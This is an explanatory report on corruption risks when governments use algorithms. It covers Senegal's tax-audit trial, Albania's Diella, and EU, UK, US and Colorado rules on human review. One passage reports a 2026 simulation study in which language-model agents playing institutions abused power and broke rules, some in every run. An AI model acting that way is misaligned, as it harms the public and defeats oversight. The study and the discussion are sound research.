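Software cannot benefit from a bribe or be punished for taking one, so the bribery condition applies to the people who control it. *Bribes for bias*, Transparency International's summary of its own working paper, uses the term "corrupt AI" for public officials' abuse of AI systems for private gain. Toamasina's draw was too simple to count as AI, but it is useful evidence for judging the four risks the summary describes.

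First, software makes wrongdoing easier to deny and distances officials from their victims. At Toamasina, an inspector with a suspicious number of one broker's declarations could say the computer had assigned them.

The second is scale, since a corrupted algorithm could affect millions of people, while a bribed official might affect a hundred. The port's IT staff did serve several brokers and inspectors at once. But manipulation on that scale also leaves a pattern in the records, while one bribe to one inspector might leave no trace. The pairing test found such a pattern at Toamasina, much as the jump below the cutoff exposed Colombia's false poverty scores.

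Transparency International also warns that if software replaces officials, there will be fewer of them to report corruption. That is plausible, but inspectors in Toamasina noticed that they never received certain brokers' declarations, and the scheme still continued until outsiders analysed the data. The case better supports the last concern, about secrecy of code and data, because the researchers could find the manipulation only after customs gave them unusually detailed records.

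Most of the examples in *Bribes for bias* are hypothetical. In one, a doctor manipulates the input to a piece of software by altering a picture of a harmless mole, so that the software classifies it as cancer and the doctor can charge for treatment.

Officials might also hand decisions to AI agents, which act with little supervision. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), Vedanta and Kumaraguru had language models play institutions such as a treasury or a parliament under three invented systems of government. Another model then searched the transcripts for abuses of power. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules in 10% of simulations under the system with the most shared oversight and in 80% under another. A small Qwen model broke them in every simulation under all three systems.

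Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the system of government mattered more than the choice of model, except for models that nearly always failed. Their percentages imply only about ten simulations for most combinations, so the exact differences are uncertain. The simulations are also very different from a real agency, but they give some reason to doubt that replacing staff with software is enough to make an office honest.

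### Albania's Diella

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a piece of software called Diella as a minister and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Diella had begun that January as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) created it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

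Legally, Diella is not a minister. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the constitution requires ministers to be people, and the presidential decree approving the cabinet did not list Diella as a member. The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister".

There is also little sign that Diella decides anything. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it had a real role in decisions, and the government had not disclosed the system's training data, its code or who supervised it. By August 2026 Rama was still saying that it would eventually help to monitor purchases and evaluate tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The government had promised that people could audit its decisions but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders.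 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes a video message of Diella presenting a new model of centralised purchasing, but this is not evidence that it chooses contractors.

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced an investigation into tenders at AKSHI, the agency behind Diella. They accuse its director and deputy director of working with criminal intermediaries and people in law enforcement to control the tenders, according to Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025). The prosecutors also allege kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and money.

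These are still accusations. IntelliNews, relaying an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported in August 2026 that prosecutors had charged the two officials and two company owners but had not indicted anyone. The accusations do not concern Diella itself, whose development was not among the suspect tenders. Headlines such as Pérez's obscure this by placing the "AI minister" inside the plot. Weeks before prosecutors announced the real case, misleading stories about Diella had appeared, which Tirana Times traced partly to Russian sources.

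By late August, police had arrested a businessman linked to the case, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). On 12 October the former director reported to prosecutors, as a court had ordered her to do while they investigate (Gazeta Shqip, *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*).

If the allegations are true, an algorithm that scored bids correctly might not have prevented the fraud. Gazeta Shqip reports that prosecutors suspect officials of writing tender criteria to favour certain companies, and the algorithm would have recommended the companies the criteria were written for. A losing bidder could still appeal, but prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

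## Tax audits in Senegal: when inspectors chose better than the algorithm

Until 2018, tax inspectors in Senegal decided which firms to audit. A firm with something to hide could bribe an inspector to leave it off the list, and an inspector could extort money from an honest firm by threatening to audit it. But inspectors who have followed an industry for years may also know which firms are lying. *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, 2018) notes that discretion lets inspectors use information that no database holds, but risks misjudgement, bias and corruption.

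Bachas, Brockmeyer, Ferreira and Sarr worked with the tax administration on its 2018 to 2020 audit programmes to test whether an algorithm would choose cases better than inspectors. Inspectors chose about half of the cases, and most of the rest were selected by risk score. The programmes included full audits, in which a team visits the firm and may request information for up to a year, and desk audits, in which one inspector checks the firm's tax returns from the office. A small share of the desk audits went to firms drawn at random.

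### How the score picked a firm

The score was a weighted sum of warning signs, not a machine-learning model. According to *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the study, the researchers built it by first merging each firm's tax returns with customs records and records of government payments to suppliers. They then looked for discrepancies, where a return conflicts with another record, and anomalies, where a firm's figures are unusual compared with those of similar firms.

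Suppose a shop declares sales of 200 million CFA francs (about $350,000), but customs records show that it imported goods worth 230 million over the same period, and it paid 30 million in wages. It seems to have spent 60 million more than it earned. This discrepancy would add between 1 and 10 points to its score, depending on how large the gap was compared with gaps at similar firms. An unusually low profit margin would count as an anomaly and add only one point. The researchers also gave discrepancies more weight, because a bad year or poor management can cause an anomaly. They added up four years of points, ranked the firms in each tax office and selected the highest-scoring ones.

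They preferred a simple formula because inspectors could understand it and explain it to taxpayers. The tax administration also had few digital records of past audits on which to train a machine-learning model.

### What the inspectors knew

Inspectors submitted their own choices before they saw the algorithm's, according to the trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018). A committee then reviewed all the lists and removed some recently audited firms and a few state-owned companies.

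The inspectors' spreadsheets marked the cases they had not chosen as "New methods". For desk audits, these cases came from either the algorithm or the random draw, and the label did not show which. For full audits, the algorithm had selected all of them, and inspectors also received the three main reasons it had selected each firm.

The head of the tax administration told staff to follow a set order that mixed the two kinds of case, but the researchers could not enforce it. They also could not legally change inspectors' pay to reward work on the algorithm's cases.

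### Fewer audits and less evasion found

Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) report in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* that audits selected by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those selected by inspectors, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. The algorithm-selected audits also did not reduce corruption.

The evasion figure has changed a lot. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) had reported 89% less evasion, with almost the same gap in the share of audits carried out (18 points). Neither abstract explains the revision. One possible cause is the treatment of audits that found nothing. The registration allowed the researchers to measure evasion in several ways, including logarithms, and percentage estimates can vary widely between such methods when many amounts are zero.

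In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, a check for the World Bank, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the code on the original data and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. That makes a copying error unlikely, but it does not test whether the data were accurate or the method was sound. Earlier versions of the original study found no clear difference in the amount of evasion detected. In every version, inspectors carried out more of the audits they had chosen themselves than of those the algorithm chose, so that result is more secure than the 47% figure.

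### The files that stayed closed

An inspector who never opens a file the algorithm selected has in effect overridden it, without recording a decision or giving a reason. The counts below, from the 2022 version, show how many audits inspectors started in 2018 and 2019. In 2020 they started about 5% of the planned desk audits, whether the algorithm or inspectors had chosen them.

| Type of audit | Chosen by inspectors | Chosen by the algorithm | Chosen at random |
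|---|---|---|---|
| Full audits started | 239 of 347 (69%) | 167 of 303 (55%) | None planned |
| Desk audits started | 346 of 693 (50%) | 249 of 786 (32%) | 119 of 364 (33%) |

These counts are rough. For one group of offices, the records show more inspector-chosen desk audits started (137) than planned (132). When the researchers adjusted for tax office, type of business and year, and included 2020, the gap was about 12 points for full audits but less than two for desk audits.

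Lack of time does not fully explain the unopened files. In the same two years, inspectors started 1,774 audits that were not in the programme, 63% of all the audits they started. Some may have been urgent, for example after a tip-off, but inspectors had some freedom over how they spent their time.

Unopened files also make it harder to judge the algorithm's choices. Suppose inspectors carry out 60 of the 100 audits they chose and 43 of the 100 the algorithm chose, and every audit finds the same amount of evasion. The algorithm's list then uncovers 28% less evasion, even though the algorithm chose firms equally well. If inspectors carry out only 36 and 19, the gap is still 17 audits, but the algorithm's list uncovers 47% less. A low total for the algorithm's list could therefore come from bad choices, unopened files or both.

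### Expertise, poor data or neglect?

Bachas and colleagues attribute their results to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. Evidence supports each explanation, but some of it could also mean that inspectors put less effort into cases they had not chosen.

Some of the inspectors' advantage probably came from choosing larger firms. In the 2019 programme, the firms they picked had average declared sales of 463 million francs, compared with 290 million for the algorithm's. If firms of both sizes hide 10% of their sales, an audit of the larger one uncovers 46 million francs and an audit of the smaller one 29 million. The early data showed similar evasion as a share of sales in the two groups. Inspectors need no private knowledge to see that large firms are worth auditing, and a formula could favour them too by ranking firms by the tax an audit is likely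 to recover. The algorithm's score instead treated low declared sales as a warning sign.

Inspectors also seem to have used information that the score didn't include. Among the desk audits they started, the algorithm's cases were about 8 percentage points less likely than the inspectors' own to end in a demand for more tax, and random cases were 15 points less likely. The score was therefore probably better than random selection but worse than an inspector, though the difference between 8 and 15 could be due to chance.

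The algorithm did better when it had more data. Only about 28% of taxpayers appeared in records from customs, government buyers or other outside sources. In full audits of these firms, the algorithm's cases were about 10 percentage points more likely than the inspectors' to reveal evasion. For firms with no such records, they were about 11 points less likely. These estimates are preliminary, but they are the best evidence that poor data held the algorithm back.

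The evidence of neglect is harder to interpret. In 2019 inspectors spent an average of 41 days on a case they had chosen and 19 on one the algorithm had chosen. The algorithm's cases may have taken less time because the firms were smaller. But an inspector who expects to find nothing may also stop looking early, and finding nothing will then seem to confirm the expectation. Firm size does not fully explain the unopened files either. In the 2022 version of their paper, Bachas and colleagues found that inspectors started a smaller share of the algorithm's cases at almost every firm size.

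Effort seems to have mattered at least a little. For some desk audits, the researchers gave inspectors the main warning signs or a spreadsheet of the firm's data. This made inspectors about 3.5 percentage points more likely to start the audit, but they did not find more evasion.

The way the experiment assigned desk audits may also have disadvantaged the algorithm. Inspectors specialise by industry or area and chose firms they knew, whereas the researchers assigned the algorithm's cases at random to inspectors within each office. A firm might therefore go to someone who knew little about its business. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) found that this kind of mismatch can delay environmental enforcement in Peru. When an automated system replaced managers in assigning cases, the share completed on time fell by 5 percentage points, because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced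 analysts. Random assignment prevents the kind of pairing that brokers bought at Toamasina, but it can also give cases to staff who lack the relevant knowledge.

A further experiment could test whether inspectors chose better firms to audit or worked harder on the cases they had picked. It would assign inspectors' choices to colleagues and hide whether an inspector or the algorithm had selected each case. If audits of the inspectors' choices still found more evasion than audits of the algorithm's, the inspectors must have chosen better firms.

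### Asking taxpayers about bribes

The researchers planned to measure corruption by asking taxpayers about bribes, gifts and attempted collusion. Between October 2020 and May 2021 they surveyed about 750 firms in the Dakar region, most of them recently audited.

Firms' answers are a weak measure of bribery. As at Toamasina, those who save tax through a bribe have no reason to report it, and a firm that an inspector extorted may fear the next audit. The survey mostly covered audited firms, so it would largely miss firms that paid to avoid an audit, the kind of bribery that best fits the original fear. Although firms did not report less corruption when the algorithm chose them, the total amount of corruption may still have changed.

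Even so, the algorithm plausibly did not reduce corruption, because it took away only one of the inspectors' choices. They still decided whether to open a file, how closely to examine it and how much of their first estimate to keep after the firm replied. In full audits at the office for lawyers, doctors and other professionals, the final amount averaged 57% of the first estimate. Many reductions are legitimate, since a firm may produce a missing document, but an inspector could also grant one in return for a bribe. A firm on the algorithm's list could pay to have its file left unopened, and so many files went unopened that one more would attract little attention.

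### Would machine learning have done better?

The simple formula may have been part of the problem, so Bachas and colleagues simulated a more sophisticated algorithm. Their replication files show that it was a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They concluded that it would have raised detected evasion only moderately. A random forest they tried early in the project had predicted past evasion about as accurately as the simple warning signs did.

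Such a model learns from past audits, which reveal evasion only at firms that someone chose to audit, just as bail records show misconduct only by defendants whom a judge released. If inspectors have always ignored a certain kind of firm, the model has no examples of what an audit there would find. Random audits can fill this gap, but inspectors had started only 119 of them in the early counts. *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025) uses data from years in which Pakistan's tax authority chose audits entirely at random.

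*Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, found a larger potential gain in Italy without random audits. Using tax records for all of the country's sole proprietors, it estimates that replacing the least productive 10% of audits with a model's choices would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. This is a more modest use of an algorithm than Senegal's, because the other 90% of audits would stay the same. The estimate also relies on much fuller records and assumes that auditors would put as much effort into the model's cases as into others.

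### A Senegalese algorithm that beat officials

Another experiment in Dakar had the opposite result. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) studied how officials valued about 41,600 properties for a new tax register. In half of 94 neighbourhoods, field staff used their own judgement. In the rest, an algorithm calculated each value from satellite images and property features that staff recorded. For a sample of properties, the researchers compared both sets of values with those of certified valuers.

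The algorithm's values were closer to the valuers' than the staff's were, with an average gap 45% smaller. A version that used no information from staff reduced the gap by 56%, partly because staff had recorded some features wrongly. The staff's errors seem to come from not knowing what homes were worth rather than from bribery, since they undervalued expensive homes even when they saw only photographs and had nothing to gain.

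Knebelmann and colleagues point to two differences between the studies. The audit inspectors were highly skilled, and the property algorithm could learn from 4,916 professional valuations, whereas the designers of the audit score had no data on how much tax each firm was really evading. Property is also harder to hide than unrecorded sales, because satellites can measure buildings. Field staff still had some advantage with the cheapest homes, which the algorithm was more likely to overvalue. The researchers suggest leaving the bottom fifth to staff if the government most wants to avoid overtaxing poor owners.

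Inspectors are therefore most likely to choose audits better than an algorithm where they are skilled, few firms appear in outside records and past audits provide little to learn from. Their advantage may shrink in Senegal because the tax administration now requires firms to file electronic lists of their transactions with each other, which provide more data for risk scoring. But better data will make little difference if inspectors still don't open the cases the algorithm selects.

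## What the law requires of human review

Senegal's inspectors often ignored the cases the algorithm chose. Lawmakers have mostly worried about the opposite failure, in which officials approve whatever the computer recommends. Green sorted the 41 documents in his survey by how each is meant to prevent this.

| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation |
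| Insist on human discretion | 14 | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

All 20 documents in the first group are laws or proposed laws. Ten of the 14 documents in the second group are about American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare, and they present the power to override the scores as a safeguard against bad predictions.

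### The EU rule on "solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Refusing Mara's rent support would have such an effect. The rule applies to public bodies and to any kind of algorithm, from a points table to a machine-learning model.

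There are three exceptions. An organisation may let a computer decide alone if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests. The last is the most useful to governments, because a legislature can use it to authorise automatic decisions on tax or benefits.

If no exception applies, Mara's city needs a person in the process. Green points out that, on a literal reading of the rule, any nominal involvement is enough, which gives agencies a reason to add a reviewer who approves everything. The rule also has no effect on many of the most disputed algorithms, because judges and child-welfare workers already make the final decisions.

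Regulators tried to close this gap with guidance. In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, required oversight to be more than "a token gesture". Green notes that under some stricter guidance, decisions should count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often.

That warning relies on the acceptance rate, which is a poor measure of independence. If the algorithm were right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer would accept 99% of its decisions and could seem to be approving them without checking.

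### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by using a nominal human reviewer. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency for information about the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

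The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court also reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation if it had made no decision.

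After SCHUFA, a reviewer's signature is no longer enough to show that a person made the decision, because a court can ask how much the score determined the outcome. The judgment should matter most to agencies that buy scores from a contractor. Its application is less clear when a city runs its own algorithm and employs its own reviewers, because the ruling concerned a score that one organisation sent to another, though the Court's concern about evasion would apply equally within one agency.

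There is no numerical threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score, and a high acceptance rate alone may not be enough. If Spanish police would have given 95% of women the same risk level without VioGén, they are not drawing strongly on its scores. A bank that follows a score because it is accurate still draws strongly on it, so a court would not need to decide whether the reliance was justified. VioGén would probably fall under the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which Green says imposes similar restrictions on criminal law enforcement.

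### What the AI Act asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and decide to disregard or reverse that output. Developers must also enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

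Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a court read "support" to include enough time, the requirement could matter a good deal to a police officer responsible for more than 100 victims.

These duties are more specific than Article 22, but they mostly concern what reviewers are able to do. No provision sets a minimum share of errors they must catch. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since teaching students about it in Skitka's experiment reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it and describe their plans for oversight, but an agency could describe a plan that does not work.

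The list of high-risk uses covers much of what governments do with algorithms:

- deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, and whether to reduce or reclaim them
- assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime or become the victim of one
- examining applications for asylum, visas and residence permits
- helping judges to research and apply the law

An agency cannot avoid the high-risk label for one of these uses just by adding a reviewer. The Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that only do preparatory work, but it never exempts one that profiles individuals.

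Under the Act's preamble, tools that tax and customs offices use for administrative procedures do not fall in the high-risk law-enforcement category. A European version of Senegal's audit score or Madagascar's import checks would therefore probably be exempt from these duties.

Many simple algorithms may also fall outside the Act. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Act would therefore not cover Mara's points table, although Article 22 of the GDPR still would. Whether the Act covers VioGén could depend partly on how its developers chose the weights. If it does, Spain might have to justify a rule that lets officers raise a score but never lower it, since under Article 14 reviewers should be able to reverse an output.

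None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the government uses listed above and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). As adopted in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

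### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK kept the EU rule after Brexit but loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation may now generally let a computer make a significant decision alone, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. Since 5 February 2026, the organisation has had to give people information about such a decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) traces these safeguards to Article 22C of the UK GDPR.

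These safeguards apply only if the decision had no "meaningful human involvement". If a reviewer was meaningfully involved in Mara's refusal, Article 22C gives her none of the four rights, even if the algorithm heavily influenced the reviewer. She could still use an ordinary appeal. A British agency may therefore want a reviewer so that it can avoid these extra duties, whereas an EU agency may need one to make its decision lawful.

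Parliament did not fully define "meaningful". Organisations must consider how far profiling determined the decision, and ministers can make regulations that declare certain kinds of involvement meaningful or not. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, warned in 2020, under the earlier law, that a decision is still solely automated if a person merely "rubber-stamped" it. According to Green, the office's guidance called for reviewers who understand the system, have the authority to disagree with it and weigh all the relevant information.

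Other duties apply whether or not a person was involved. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) also tests the tools against human rights law, general public law and the duty of public bodies to consider equality. In a 2020 case about facial recognition, South Wales Police relied on the fact that officers checked each match before acting on it. The Court of Appeal held that this did not satisfy the equality duty, because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The judges observed that people also make mistakes, particularly in recognising faces.

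### A duty to ask whether the algorithm works

Huq argues that an older rule should also make agencies investigate the algorithms they rely on. Under this rule, which Lord Diplock set out in *Tameside* (1976), a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. In that case, a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools and had little time to select pupils for them. The education secretary ordered it to go ahead with an earlier plan for comprehensive schools, partly because teachers had threatened not to help with the selection, but he had not found out whether the council could manage without their help.

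Huq argues that an authority relying heavily on an AI recommendation should look into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. Mara's city would have to ask, for instance, whether anyone had tested its algorithm on people whose hours vary. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns councils in *AI in local decision making* that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where important data came from or how good it was. Huq writes about AI, but the *Tameside* principle doesn't depend on the technology, so it should apply to a points table too.

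The duty to gather enough information before deciding is easy to meet. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court said it is mainly up to the authority to decide what inquiries to make. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because more inquiries would have been sensible. A city that had read one favourable test by the software's supplier might therefore meet the duty, even if its own reviewers never caught an error.

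Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt. He argues that the more an authority relies on a system, the more irrational it is to know nothing about the system's reliability. He also cites a 2019 Court of Appeal judgment for the point that relevant information matters more when an authority has wide discretion.

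Huq's approach would need no new legislation, but Craig's worry is reasonable, because authorities would still be the first to judge their own inquiries. A claimant also has to discover that an algorithm was involved. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), a UK parliamentary report, found that people often do not know when one has been used, and described the law as "patchy and confused". Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, argued in a lecture that the methods of judicial review are not yet fully suited to automated decisions (Sales, 2025).

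### Canada's rule depends on what is at stake

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems, including simple rule-based ones, whether they assist an official or replace one, so an agency can't avoid the directive by adding a human reviewer. The agency assesses how serious the effects of a decision could be and assigns the system to one of four levels. At the lower two levels, the system may make the decision without a person. In the 2021 version that Green surveyed, decisions at the top two levels required human intervention at specific points, and a person had to make the final decision.

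The directive requires human review where mistakes do the most harm. But an official who accepts every recommendation still makes the final decision, so this requirement does not by itself prevent deference. The directive also doesn't bind provinces or cities, which run many of the services people use most.

### A high-impact label that agencies can avoid

US federal agencies follow a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires extra safeguards for "high-impact AI", including an assessment of the system's effects, adequate training for staff and a chance for people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these. The memorandum covers a system if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety.

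*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) criticises the Department of Homeland Security for using human review to avoid the high-impact label. In its latest inventory of AI systems, the department classified several tools that the memorandum presumed to be high-impact as not high-impact, because staff did not fully rely on their output.

The department's reason does not match the test, because an output can be "a principal basis" for a decision even if an official also considers other information. Froude's best example is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border and alerts agents. The department says the AI only signals that something is there. But agents cannot watch the whole border, so where they go depends largely on the alerts, and nobody reviews the people the system fails to flag.

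Froude, who works for the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, also calls it a myth that people can judge an output without being influenced by it. This general claim goes further than the evidence. Allegheny's workers often sent families for investigation despite scores that were too low. But people can be influenced by an algorithm without obeying it. In the European Commission's experiment, professionals rejected much of the algorithms' advice and still made different choices because of it.

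The risk tool used in immigration detention could also avoid the label without adding a reviewer. The memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems whose behaviour depends only on rules written by people, and the tool is a points table.

### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

In May 2026, the Colorado General Assembly replaced an earlier AI law with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Under the new law, an organisation has duties when an automated output "materially influences" a decision about matters such as work, housing or public benefits. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring a person.

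Colorado's attorney general had to turn this definition into workable rules. The office filed a draft on 11 August and accepted comments until late October (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that the draft offered two versions of the presumption, which differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut.

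The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter on recruitment, quotes the main provisions. If an organisation looks at a person's score, rank or recommendation before or during the decision, the rules presume that this output materially influenced the result. To rebut this presumption, the organisation needs evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information. The decision-maker must also have had enough time and expertise to do the review, and the authority to disagree.

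In one example from the rules, a hiring manager interviews candidates and reads their work but also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review, while a manager who just hires the top-ranked candidate cannot.

The rules also accept a decision that departed from the algorithm's output as evidence of independence. This has the same weakness as the European guidance, because a harmful override would count as much as a correction. An organisation might encourage a few overrides just to produce this evidence.

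A person who receives an unfavourable decision must get an explanation of the algorithm's role within 30 days, and may ask for "meaningful human review". Since this comes after the decision, it is closer to an appeal than to the human review discussed so far. Green had complained that none of the policies he surveyed defined "meaningful". Colorado does, and its reviewer must:

- have the power to change the decision
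- consider the available primary evidence
- have training for the review
- not "default to the system output"
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind it

The adopted rules give the organisation 45 days to complete this review and forbid AI from assisting in it. The reviewer may still see the original score, so the ban does not rule out automation bias. The law requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could let an organisation refuse one that costs too much.

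It is unclear whether Colorado's law binds public bodies. Its list of covered decisions includes public benefits, but its duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", and it does not expressly mention government agencies. A company that runs a benefits algorithm for the state is more clearly covered than a county office that runs its own. The law also exempts some fraud-prevention technology, so a system like the one behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal might be exempt. The list does not include decisions about bail or child-protection investigations.

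Enforcement is also uncertain. Staney reports that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final in early December, and that a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before any enforcement action.

### Green's alternative and its problems

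Green thinks better definitions will not solve the problem. Many reviewers already have the power to override and still use it badly, and studies suggest that explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust wrong recommendations more. He also sees a contradiction in what the law requires of reviewers. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing if they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so a score that changes none is useless.

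He also warns that a reviewer gives senior officials someone to blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" detectives. The department's leaders had chosen to use the system, which the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes "institutional oversight". Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify that use in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves officials' decisions and that the planned human review works. Without that evidence, or if the algorithm violated basic rights, the agency could not use it. The agency would then publish its justification and wait for public review and approval.

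The studies in Pennsylvania and Colorado give some reason to doubt Green's pessimism about reviewers. He cites the first Allegheny study as an exception, and the Colorado trial later found fewer injuries among children whose child-protection teams could see a score. But the results also support his demand for evidence, because nobody could have known how well the teams would use the score without testing them.

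The practical objection is that a full trial takes a lot of work. The Colorado trial needed 16 months of reports and access to hospital records, and a small city could not easily do the same for every points table. An agency could meet the same need with less work by running a small trial or using evidence from similar offices, but the results might not apply to its own staff. Delay also does harm if officials make worse decisions without an algorithm than they would with it.

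Public approval protects unpopular groups less well. For instance, a legislature friendly to the president might have approved removing "release" from the immigration detention tool. Approval would also have to cover later changes like that one, not just the original tool. Colorado's law takes a small step in this direction by requiring developers to tell organisations using their systems about important updates and to keep version records for three years.

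### What if the reviewer is dishonest?

Most of these rules assume that reviewers are honest but may not pay enough attention. A reviewer who takes a €200 bribe to approve a false claim is still involved in the decision and may understand the algorithm well. Under Colorado's rules, the corrupt override could serve as evidence of independent judgment. Rights to an explanation or a second review don't help much, because the person who paid the bribe has no reason to use them.

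A few provisions make corruption harder. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, the AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A corrupt reviewer would then need a partner or a careless colleague. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. The Act also requires users to ensure that the data they enter are relevant and sufficiently representative, but this would not stop a clerk from recording a false income.

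Ordinary criminal law covers dishonest reviewers more directly. The UN Convention against Corruption, which nearly every country has joined, requires states to make it a crime to bribe an official to act or to refrain from acting. A reviewer who takes money to leave a wrong recommendation unchanged is therefore as guilty as one who takes money to override a recommendation.

The UK's Bribery Act 2010 also covers officials who improperly demand money for a correct decision, so a reviewer who charged Mara for correcting a wrongful refusal would commit a crime. Even without a bribe, a clerk who invents a child to get a friend a payment may commit fraud by abuse of position. The offence of misconduct in public office can also cover serious, deliberate abuses, such as favouring a political party's supporters. A bill introduced in 2025 proposed to replace the misconduct offence with new ones.

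In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the main federal bribery law for state and local officials does not cover a thank-you gift given afterwards without an earlier agreement. A claimant could therefore thank a county reviewer with such a gift without breaking that law, although state law or ethics rules may forbid it.

Proof is usually the harder problem. Investigators could use the pairing test used at Toamasina to decide where to look, but a prosecutor would still need evidence of a bribe or an agreement, such as bank records or a witness.

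Laws on algorithms could help by requiring better records. The AI Act makes organisations keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but it expressly requires the logs to identify the people who checked a result only when the system is used for remote biometric identification. A benefits office could therefore comply without its logs showing which reviewer approved a suspicious claim. Colorado's presumption gives organisations a reason to record who reviewed a case and what they looked at, because they need that evidence to rebut it. The state wrote the rule to catch passive reviewers, but an investigator could use the same records to find a reviewer who often overrides the algorithm for the same few claimants.

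## How to design and audit human review

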